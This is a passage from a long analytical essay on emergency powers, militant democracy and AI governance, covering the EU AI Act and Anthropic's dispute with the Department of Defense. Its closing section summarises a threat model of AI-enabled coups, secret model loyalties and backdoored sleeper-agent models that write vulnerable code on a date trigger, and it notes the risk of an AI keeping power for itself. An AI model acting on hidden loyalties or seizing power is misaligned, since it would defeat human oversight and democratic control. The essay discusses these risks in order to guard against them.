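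Supporters argue that a foreign campaign can target several countries at once, so governments that share warnings will notice it sooner. They can also say that fact-checkers add speech instead of removing it. Some critics find the programme too weak, because it adds few binding duties and the centre has little power over governments that don't cooperate. Others fear that officials will choose friendly fact-checkers and press platforms to follow those fact-checkers' judgements. The fear is reasonable where a platform faces a large fine for doing too little about election risks. The Commission could reduce it by publishing every request it makes to a platform during an election campaign, and by ensuring that the officials who supervise platforms don't control fact-checkers' funding.

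### Source, falsehood and viewpoint

The Venice Commission and Judge Mendez work in very different legal traditions, but both are more willing to accept rules about money, identity or voting procedure than rules about what candidates say. This suggests the general principle that a democracy may punish deception about who is speaking but should not decide which political claims are true. The table applies this principle to some common proposals.

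| What the rule forbids | What an official must find out | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recordings presented as real | Whether the person said it | Parody that some viewers believe |
| Automated accounts posing as people | Who or what runs the account | A dissident who hides behind a false name |
| Hidden payment for political posts | Who paid | A fan who promotes a candidate for nothing |
| Lies about when or how to vote | The official voting rules | An honest mistake |
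| False claims about policies | Which side is right | Most campaign speeches |
| Content that undermines trust in elections | Whether the distrust is justified | An accurate report of fraud |

The first four rules are reasonably safe because an official can apply them without taking a political side. Lies about voting procedure are false claims rather than deception about identity, so the principle needs an exception for them. The exception is small because the date of an election, for example, is not a matter of political opinion.

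The last two rules would make officials judge the argument itself. Even if officials were fair, a rule against falsehood might also affect one side more than the other. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. A regulator who fined every false claim would then fine the right-leaning side more often, and that side would hardly believe the regulator was neutral.

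Rules about identity can suppress valuable anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law requiring the owner of every political account to prove their name would catch bot networks, but it would also expose people who fear their employer or their government. A narrower rule could forbid one person or organisation from secretly running hundreds of accounts presented as different people. A platform could often detect such a network from its technical traces and leave a single anonymous critic alone.

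Officials can also enforce a neutral rule selectively. Romania's rules on hidden campaign money applied to every party. The authorities excluded Georgescu over his campaign, but Snoop's report suggested that a governing party had paid for some of the same publicity. A court reviewing such a case should ask how the authorities treated similar conduct by other candidates.

The principle does almost nothing about the danger from openly partisan chatbots. A chatbot that campaigns for a party, names its sponsor and argues well deceives nobody about its identity, even if it changes many minds. A democracy should probably accept this, because campaigns exist to win people over and rival parties can use the same tools. But when a company secretly instructs its general-purpose chatbot to favour one candidate, users think they are getting the chatbot's ordinary answer. A law could therefore require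 the company to disclose the instruction, without anyone having to judge whether the answer is true.

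## How protective powers are turned against opponents, and how to make them end

Officials misuse a neutral rule when they enforce it against only one side, and authoritarian drift can go much further. Legislators can widen a vague definition, governments can keep emergency measures after the emergency ends, new rulers can inherit powers their predecessors created, and judges who might object can lose their independence. Estonia went through most of this in six years, under a leader Loewenstein admired.

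### Estonia's six-year emergency

On 12 March 1934 Konstantin Päts, the Estonian prime minister, declared a six-month state of emergency. He closed down the War of Independence Veterans' League, a radical right movement, and the police arrested several hundred of its leading members. Päts told parliament that the Veterans had been planning to seize power, and parliament approved the emergency. Three days later he postponed the elections due in April, in which he was running for head of state against the Veterans' candidate, Andres Larka.

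In 1937, Loewenstein called this "the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods." He knew that Päts had almost unlimited powers and allowed only one party, but thought Päts clearly meant this to be temporary. A 1936 plebiscite had favoured a new constitution, and Loewenstein expected democracy to return with it.

Historians have since found little evidence of the alleged plot. Kenkmann's *No Sensational Disclosures* examines the reports that diplomats from six countries sent home, and concludes that the diplomats thought Päts feared losing the election. They had learned most of what they knew from the Veterans' opponents, which makes their doubts about Päts more convincing. Each candidate for head of state needed 10,000 signatures. By the day before the coup, Larka had 52,436 and Päts had 8,969, although signatures are a poor guide to votes. In 1935 a court convicted 37 Veterans,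 but only of waging a bitter political campaign that endangered public security, and it suspended their short sentences.

Päts has had defenders. The political scientist Juan Linz thought that without the coup Estonia would have become undemocratic anyway, with a fascist movement playing an important part. Estonian historians who have studied the Veterans, however, see little resemblance to the Nazis or the Italian fascists. Even if Linz was right about the danger in March 1934, that danger could hardly justify the next six years, because the police had arrested the Veterans' leaders at the start and the movement offered no resistance.

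In September 1934 Päts extended the emergency by a year. He cut short a special session of parliament when some members began to criticise him, and governed by decree for the next few years. A new constitution took effect in January 1938, but according to *Autoritaarrežiimi areng Eestis aastatel 1934–1940*, a doctoral thesis on the regime, political parties remained illegal and the press silenced.

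That April, just before the new parliament met, Päts issued a new emergency law by decree. *Universal Means of Governance* (2018) explains that the old law had mentioned war and other threats to the country's existence, whereas the new one required only that domestic security and public order needed protection. The article takes its title from the government's description of the emergency. Officials hinted that they might end the emergency if parliament passed other security laws, but the lower chamber rejected two such bills, and Päts extended it again in September 1939.

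In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union forced Estonia to accept a new government under Johannes Vares. The new government immediately used Päts's emergency powers against its opponents, including his old associates and the democrats who had opposed him. The thesis argues that this made it easier for Vares to end Estonian independence. That may be so, but Soviet troops already occupied the country, and Latvia and Lithuania lost their independence the same summer. Päts's emergency mattered more because it had already left Estonians without parties, a free press or a recent fair election when they most needed them.

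### Why Finland stayed democratic

In 1930 Finland's far-right Lapua movement kidnapped and beat left-wing politicians, and the authorities kept the Communists out of that October's election. The Social Democrats, who opposed the new emergency laws, won one seat too few to block them. But when Lapua supporters took up arms at Mäntsälä in early 1932, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud used those laws to stop them.

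Päts stood to gain by closing down a movement that might have beaten him at the polls, whereas Svinhufvud acted against armed men whose movement had helped bring him to power. Finland also kept holding elections. Svinhufvud left office after losing the presidency in 1937, and the Social Democrats joined the government a few weeks later. When the interior minister, Urho Kekkonen, tried to ban the Lapuans' successor party in 1938, a Helsinki court refused to uphold the ban.

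It is hard to say which of these differences mattered most. Finns had elected a parliament by universal suffrage since 1907, although Loewenstein thought they had no experience of governing themselves, and that habit may have protected them more than any clause in the emergency laws. Not everybody got their rights back, since the Communist Party remained illegal until 1944. Still, voters could remove the people who held the powers, and a court could rule that a minister had gone too far. Estonians had lost the ability to vote out their leaders within a week of the coup.

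### Russia widens the meaning of extremism

Russia passed its law on extremism in July 2002, during a period of terrorism and attacks by neo-Nazi gangs. The law covered terrorism, attempts to seize power and incitement of hatred, but inciting hatred between social groups counted as extremism only if it involved violence or calls for violence. In 2007 parliament removed that condition, so prosecutors could bring cases over peaceful criticism of a group such as the police. The Venice Commission criticised the change in 2012 and found the law's definitions too broad.

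Russian courts used the extremism law against neo-Nazi groups, but in 2007 they also banned the National Bolshevik Party, a radical movement known for occupying government offices. In April 2017 the Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse to carry weapons. The law treats claims that one religion is superior to others as extremism, though most religions make such claims. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the ban on the Jehovah's Witnesses was unlawful and criticized the law for defining extremism without requiring violence or hatred.

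By then the government had turned the law on its main political rival, Alexei Navalny. On 4 June 2021 President Vladimir Putin signed an amendment to the election rules that barred people involved with an extremist organisation from running for parliament, even if they had been involved before any court banned it. Five days later a Moscow court declared Navalny's organisations extremist. In November 2023 the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement," which has no members, address or leader, so prosecutors can apply the ban to almost anyone. Since September 2025 Russians can also be fined for deliberately searching online for works on the government's list of extremist material.

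Russia would probably have become a dictatorship without this law, because the government had already taken control of the main television channels while parliament was still debating it. But the law made it easier to present repression as routine. Prosecutors could charge Navalny's colleagues without new powers by broadening their interpretation of a definition that parliament had written for violent gangs.

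### Turkey's party closures

Turkey's Constitutional Court has closed about 25 parties since the 1960s, most of them under the constitution the army imposed after its 1980 coup. The parties were mainly communist, Islamist or Kurdish. Many of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in nearly every case that Turkey had violated their freedom of association. Refah, the Welfare Party, is the well-known exception.

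Turkish judges sometimes required little evidence to close a party. In 1991 they closed the United Communist Party, about a year after its founding and before it had really begun work, partly because it called itself communist and partly because its programme referred to a Kurdish nation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in 1998 that Turkey could not ban a party merely for its name, or for wanting to discuss the Kurds' situation peacefully. Turkish judges closed five pro-Kurdish parties between 1993 and 2009, and the European Court found a violation in all five cases. Its rulings came years too late to save the parties, whose members usually founded another one.

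Prosecutors and judges, rather than elected governments, usually directed these closures. They belonged to a secular establishment that distrusted many elected politicians. Those politicians later gained control of the same powers. The AKP had narrowly escaped closure in 2008. In March 2021 a chief prosecutor appointed by its leader, President Erdoğan, applied to close the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party, the third-largest in parliament. Erdoğan's nationalist ally had been demanding the case for months.

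By that time Turkish courts were much weaker. Within a day of the failed coup of July 2016, the body that supervises judges suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors. Police also arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. That October the remaining members declined to review the government's emergency decrees, although the court had reviewed some in the 1990s. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports that the government used its emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

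Turkey's constitution did put a time limit on the emergency. Parliament had to renew it every three months, and did so seven times by simple majority. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force and many opposition politicians in prison, voters narrowly approved a new constitution that gave the president far more power. The emergency ended in July 2018, and within days parliament put several of its powers into ordinary law.

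### Do emergency powers predict decline?

These countries are memorable because things went wrong there. To find out whether emergencies usually damage democracy, researchers also have to count the countries where little happened. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their summary for Good Authority gives 59 percent, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

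The comparison accounted for differences in economic development and inequality, but it could not account for leaders' intentions. A leader who already plans to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, in which case the plan causes both the declaration and the democratic decline. A war or an uprising can also cause both.

Natural disasters help with part of this problem, because leaders cannot cause earthquakes. Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, compared emergencies with different causes in 170 countries. Democracy declined after governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after emergencies over terrorism, and improved after emergencies over natural disasters. If emergency powers were harmful by themselves, we would expect some decline after disasters too. But the improvement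 is suspiciously large, at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps countries are more likely to formally declare a disaster emergency when they are already becoming more democratic. Governments may also need milder powers after a flood than after a riot.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz found a similar pattern in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after emergencies declared over domestic, human-caused events, but not after natural disasters. Abuse was less likely where the highest court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. Countries with strong courts tend to have other advantages, which may explain part of the difference, but the finding fits what happened in Finland and Turkey.

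The studies agree least about terrorism. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) looked at 79 countries and found that repression generally increased substantially after a government declared an emergency. This does not quite contradict Rydén and colleagues, since a government can detain many innocent people while elections and newspapers carry on as before.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* (2026) compares how leaders used emergencies in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government ruled under one emergency after another from 2015, first over migration, then Covid and then the war in Ukraine, and often used the powers for unrelated purposes. All five countries were chosen because their democracies had declined, so the comparison cannot show how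 often an emergency leads to decline. South Korea's case does show that decline can be stopped. When President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law there on 3 December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted within hours to end it.

Rak (2022), in *Neo-militant Democracy and (Un)fulfilled Destination of Consolidated Democracies*, tested whether militant democracy itself leads to abuse, as Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's arbitrariness objection implies. She followed the six founding members of the European Union from 2008 to 2019. All six restricted some political freedoms, and France, Italy and Germany added new restrictions, but all remained democracies. This is good evidence that such measures do not always lead to authoritarian rule. It is less informative about weaker democracies, and twelve years may be too short to test a claim about the long run.

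Even in this group, France's civil liberties rating fell. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, lowered it after the government extended the emergency it had declared over the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks of the attacks, the police had used the emergency powers to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before an international summit. The emergency lasted almost two years. Parliament then put milder versions of several of the powers into an ordinary law. The most controversial ones were due to expire in 2020, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

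The research as a whole suggests that emergency powers are most dangerous when held by leaders who already want to weaken their opponents. Nobody can reliably identify those leaders beforehand, so the rules have to work whoever is in office.

### Section 215 and the sunset clause

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep a power must win a vote to do so. Without such a clause, opponents must win a vote to repeal the power, and most legislatures find it easier to do nothing.

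Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act is probably the best-known test of the idea. Congress passed the act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order companies to hand over "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, including business records. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it nine times:

- In December 2005 and February 2006 Congress passed two extensions of a few weeks each while it argued about reforms. In March 2006 it renewed the section until the end of 2009 and made most of the act's other temporary powers permanent.
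- Two more extensions, in December 2009 and February 2010, kept it going until February 2011. A short one followed, and in May 2011 Congress extended it to June 2015.
- It lapsed for a day in June 2015. Congress then revived it in a narrower form, until December 2019.
- A ninth extension lasted until 15 March 2020, when the section expired. Investigators could still use it for cases that had begun earlier.

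For most of this time, members of Congress did not know what they were renewing. In May 2006 the secret court accepted the government's argument that the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were relevant to terrorism investigations. Officials offered members classified briefings, but many did not attend, and many House members did not receive the explanatory letter before the 2011 vote. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. In January 2014 an official oversight board reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

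The deadline became useful once people knew what the programme did. In May 2015, less than a month before section 215 was due to expire, a federal appeals court ruled that it had never authorised the programme. Supporters of surveillance could not simply block a reform bill, because they would then have lost the whole section, so they had to accept an end to the government's bulk collection of phone records. A sunset clause can therefore force a compromise, but only if legislators know enough about how the power is used to negotiate over it. If a government orders companies to use an AI filter, legislators would need to know at least what the filter looks for, how many people it flags, and how often it is right.

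### Ackerman's rising majorities

Turkey's parliament and the US Congress could both renew a power by simple majority for as long as they liked. Ackerman (2004), a Yale law professor, proposed a scheme that makes each renewal harder. He designed it for the months after a terrorist attack, when a government may need to detain suspects without the usual evidence. It works like this:

1. The government can act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature is not in session.
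2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60 percent of the votes, and the two after that 70 percent.
4. Every later extension of two months requires 80 percent.

Ackerman thinks a large majority of legislators will support almost anything just after an attack, so a strict voting requirement at the start would achieve little. As fear fades, smaller and smaller groups gain the power to end the emergency. A member who has already voted for the emergency twice can change sides without looking weak on terrorism. The government knows it will need the opposition's votes later, so it has a reason to use its powers sparingly from the beginning.

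The government also has a reason to hide its mistakes from the people whose votes it needs. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that supervise the emergency, along with immediate access to all government documents. Those committees would report before each vote, and an inquiry led by the opposition would publish its findings within a year of the emergency's end.

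There seem to be enough dissenters for this to work. Ackerman counted 115 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives who had sided with a civil liberties group in at least 80 percent of the votes it scored, and only 88 would be needed to defeat an extension at the 80 percent stage. The votes on Section 215 are another rough check. The House passed the main renewal bill in December 2005 by 251 votes to 174, or 59 percent, and the extension of May 2011 by 250 to 153, or 62 percent. Neither vote came close to 80 percent, though some members might have voted differently if the rule had required that share.

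Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, find Ackerman's design vague about which powers an emergency would bring. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his solution. If politicians are too frightened or too ambitious to protect liberty after an attack, it is hard to see why they would agree to limit their own powers. They might agree in a quiet period, when nobody knows which party will hold power in the next emergency, but few politicians think about emergencies then.

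### An emergency order against an AI capability

Suppose government testers discover that several AI models can break into water companies' control systems. The government orders developers to switch off this ability for everyone except approved security staff. The legislature has 100 members, who all vote each time. The table applies Ackerman's scheme, with invented dates and votes.

| Date | Votes needed | Opponents needed to end the order | What happens |
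|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None | None can yet | The government issues the order, which lapses after a week unless the legislature approves it |
| 8 March | 51 | 50 | 92 members vote for it, since nobody wants to take the blame for poisoned water |
| 8 May | 60 | 41 | Water companies have repaired half of their systems, and 77 members vote to continue |
| 8 July | 70 | 31 | Most systems are safe, but small security firms complain that they still cannot get approval. The order survives with 71 votes |
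| 8 September | 80 | 21 | A few companies ask for more time. Only 64 members vote to continue, and the order ends |

Before each vote, a committee with an opposition majority would see the test results and the list of people who had been refused access. Complaints before the July vote would matter a lot because the government could not risk losing two more supporters, so it would probably approve the small firms quickly. Water companies would also have a reason to hurry, because they would know they could not count on protection after the summer.

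In September, developers could switch the ability back on, although nearly two thirds of the legislature opposed this. The government could not simply reissue the order the next day. Under Ackerman's rule, a new emergency would at first need the same 80 percent majority, and the requirement would fall by one step every two months. But the government could still ask the legislature for an ordinary law to protect the remaining water companies, or ask a court to restrict one especially dangerous model.

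Six months is also a sensible length because by September anyone could probably download an open-weight model with much the same ability. The order would then mostly restrict people willing to obey it.

### A danger that stays, and votes from habit

The scheme suits the water companies because they can repair their systems. It would work much less well for an AI capability for designing pathogens, because people do not become immune to a new virus after six months. At the fourth vote, 21 members could end the restriction while the danger was just as great. Ackerman concedes that his scheme would not work against attacks that continue for years, and a permanent danger poses the same problem.

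A government facing a lasting danger should therefore use the emergency period to prepare an ordinary law, with public hearings and a definition that courts can interpret. But an ordinary law lets a majority make a restriction permanent without ever reaching 80 percent, as the French parliament did with emergency powers. One safeguard would be to let the ordinary law cover only the danger that prompted the order. A legislature that also wanted to restrict political uses of AI would have to argue for that separately.

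Requiring larger and larger majorities for renewal also fails when nearly everyone votes yes without thinking. After the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed a temporary terrorism law in a few days. It renewed or replaced the law regularly for 25 years, often after short debates in a nearly empty chamber, and passed a permanent one in 2000. In Israel, as Ackerman notes, a simple majority can renew a state of emergency for a year at a time, and the country has been under one since 1948. An 80 percent rule would help only if a fifth of the members cared enough to object. Few may object on behalf of unpopular people, or of users who do not know they are restricted.

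The opposite danger is that a small minority will block a restriction for bad reasons. An AI company that wanted to sell a dangerous capability would have to persuade only 21 of the 100 members, rather than 50. Each of those members could also demand a favour in return for a vote. The scheme would need strict rules on lobbying, and the committee should publish what companies told its members.

Some governments will ignore the rules altogether. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 emergency declarations and classes 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to violate the constitution, and so, surprisingly, were governments that needed a second chamber of parliament to approve the declaration. Perhaps governments sometimes skip a vote they expect to lose. If so, a very demanding rule could lead to more violations. Päts would have passed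 Ackerman's first test, since every party in parliament supported him in March 1934, but he sent the members home when they began to object that September.

### Court review, notice and compensation

A judge can examine whether the facts still justify restricting particular people, a question legislators often avoid. After September 2001, Britain allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled by eight votes to one that this violated their human rights, partly because the government did not detain British suspects who were just as dangerous. The judges could not strike the law down, but the power was due to expire unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament let it expire in March 2005 and replaced it with restrictions such as curfews. As with section 215, the combination of a ruling and a deadline was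 more effective than either would have been alone.

A court could review the evidence for a lasting AI restriction every year and make the government prove its case again from the beginning. Otherwise, judges may check only whether anything has changed since their last decision, and leave an early mistake uncorrected. For models that are replaced every few months, yearly review is enough only if the developer can also ask for an earlier hearing when new tests appear.

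People can challenge a restriction only if they know about it. In Turkey, many officials learned of their dismissal when they found their names in lists attached to emergency decrees that gave no individual reasons. Six months after the coup attempt, the government created a commission to hear complaints. By early 2023, it had received about 127,000 applications and accepted about 18,000. Some people waited years for an answer. An AI company that refuses a request because of a government order should tell the user which order is the reason, when it ends, and where to complain. If that would help an attacker, the company could give a general notice and keep the technical details secret.

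Compensation often comes so late that it has no effect on the officials who caused the harm. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and Congress agreed to pay the survivors only in 1988. Ackerman proposes that governments pay everyone detained under an emergency in full for the time they lost. Besides being fair, this would make a government consider the cost of holding innocent people before detaining more.

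The same rule would need limits for AI. Compensating developers for the profits they lost on a dangerous capability would reward them for building it. It makes more sense to compensate a user whose account a company closed on false suspicion, or a small firm that lost its main tool because officials misread a test. The payments should come from the budget of the agency that asked for the restriction, so that its officials have a reason to check their evidence and to lift the restriction when it is no longer needed.

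## Restraining governments and AI companies themselves

A party that controlled Germany's federal government and both chambers of parliament would be safe from a ban, because only those bodies could apply for one. This gap exists because the founders of militant democracy designed it to stop challengers, and they trusted incumbents to use it. Nearly all the laws in Loewenstein's 1937 survey gave governments power over movements seeking to replace them.

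The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in 2016 that open coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while elected leaders more often weakened the checks on their own power through legal steps, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

A few measures can be used against incumbents. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. The opposition controlled parliament, so it was able and willing to bring the case. The European Union can suspend a member government's voting rights, but only if all the other members agree, and for years Hungary and Poland protected each other. Withholding money worked somewhat better. In December 2022 the EU froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and Hungary later passed some judicial reforms to unlock other EU funds.

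Germany acted before it had such an incumbent. In December 2024, parliament wrote into the Basic Law that the Constitutional Court has sixteen judges and that each serves a single twelve-year term, so a future government would need two thirds of both chambers to change either rule. Parliament left out the requirement that judges be elected by a two-thirds vote, so an ordinary majority can still repeal that requirement.

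### Controls that stop at the user

Controls on AI misuse mostly restrict users. Someone who asks a chatbot about nerve agents has to get past a filter, and the company can close their account, but a defence ministry that runs a model on its own systems faces few of these obstacles.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the monitoring of Claude Gov, the version of its AI model that Anthropic supplies to American security agencies. A program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the program can't block anything. The company's rules forbid certain uses, but it has no technical means of enforcing them once an agency has the model. There is good reason for these limits, since no military would let a supplier read its secret requests, but they mean that Anthropic monitors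 its most powerful users least.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, whose courts can still review what their agencies do. But the officials who want to use a system are the first to decide whether its purpose is national security. Barez, Friend and colleagues observe in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) that the exemption has left this area open to challenge and interpretation.

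The Act does cover the police. Since February 2025 it has forbidden them to identify people in public places in real time from their faces or other biometric features, except for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to people's lives or safety
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

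The member state must first pass a law that allows such searches, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency the police can begin at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. The Act is more lenient about searches of recorded footage, which it regulates but does not ban.

Hungary showed how much that difference can matter. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Budapest Pride and to use facial recognition to find people who attended a banned march. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The Act's list of crimes does not include attending a march, so the police could not lawfully have identified marchers live. But they could have filmed the march and searched the footage the next morning, and the rules for such searches had not yet taken effect.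 By most estimates more than 100,000 people marched that June, and the size of the crowd probably protected them better than the Act did. The police announced afterwards that they would not pursue the marchers.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The United States has no comparable law, so in 2025 and 2026 the limits on the military's use of Anthropic's AI model depended on a contract. The two-year agreement between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was worth up to $200 million. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

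In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

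| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 9 March | Anthropic files two lawsuits, because the department has relied on two different statutes |
| 26 March | A federal court in California temporarily blocks one designation, and the government appeals |
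| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refuses to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in California rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had done so without first giving the company a hearing. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three challenged actions. It had claimed that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a backdoor, but abandoned most of this argument when the evidence showed that the company had no such access. Officials' conduct also made the alleged danger hard to believe. On 4 March, after the designation,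 the under secretary who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit saw the same dispute as a disagreement about a product. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority rejected the free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarises the majority's view that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting (ABC News, 2026).

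The majority's concern about reliability is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for non-military work, as Hegseth's announcement did. The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation in April after weighing the military's needs during a war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the effect on other companies. Anthropic argues in its petition that any American firm may now fear punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

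The petition was still pending in mid-November, and for now only one of the two designations stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's main argument is a strong democratic one. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove Amodei. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, says a company may refuse the military's business but should not join its systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The department also had some evidence for its worry. The under secretary testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception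 to a restriction, which nobody would want to do during a missile attack.

Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up with the technology. Police usually need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but American agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. An analyst could once study only a few people this way, but an AI model could combine records of the purchases, journeys and contacts of millions, and each step might be lawful. Anthropic's argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

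The company's case is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. The department regularly tests weapons and has its own policy on autonomous ones, so it may judge their reliability at least as well as a supplier. On surveillance, the department would be judging the limits of its own power. "All lawful uses" is also a less certain limit than it sounds, because government lawyers interpret the law first, sometimes in secret, as they did when they decided that Section 215 covered nearly everyone's phone records.

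Contracts are nevertheless a poor way to protect civil liberties. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the surveillance could go ahead with another supplier despite Anthropic's refusal. Both sides' arguments are stronger as reasons for Congress to act. Its members are elected, which answers the government's objection, and a statute would bind both the department and every supplier.

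Amodei had asked for such a law a month before the ultimatum, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate uses of AI that democracies should rule out entirely. His example was a government that records everything people say in public and uses AI to work out who is loyal. He thought the US Constitution would probably allow this, so he proposed new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He treated autonomous weapons as a harder case because they can also help defend a democracy, and asked for close scrutiny and safeguards against control by too few people.

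These proposals are a start, but they do not include draft legal text. A useful statute would have to specify how many people's data an agency may combine before it needs a warrant, and who can sue when the agency breaks the rule. A constitutional amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the states, so ordinary legislation is the realistic option.

### How a small group could take power

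Amodei's fear of too few people in control is the subject of a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
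2. Advanced AI could do these people's work, so a leader would need fewer of them.
3. The leader could make this AI workforce obey one person instead of the law.
4. Someone who helped to build the AI could also give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while other people put it to use, for instance in the army.
5. If one company or government were far ahead, a few people inside it might have abilities that nobody else could match.
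6. A small group could therefore take power even in an established democracy.

*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its own report, names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three routes to a coup: subverting an existing army, building a private one, and using AI to dismantle checks and balances after winning an election.

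The first step has recent support. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it said that parliament was able to end martial law partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines loyal to Yoon might have carried them out fully. Some evidence also suggests that secret loyalties are possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a model can hide a trigger, but not that it can hide a plan to help one person take over a country.

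A sceptic can question the second step, because plotters with a brilliant plan would still need tanks, and other people would notice the factories needed to build a private robot army. The argument therefore depends on armies first handing over a lot of their work to AI. A reader commenting on the version of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong also objects that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and an AI with aims of its own could then keep it. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it also increases the danger from reckless ones.

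The table sets out the main safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, with a difficulty for each.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An AI workforce that obeys one leader | Developers train AI to refuse to help with coups. Governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup | In a constitutional crisis, both sides may say they are stopping a coup |
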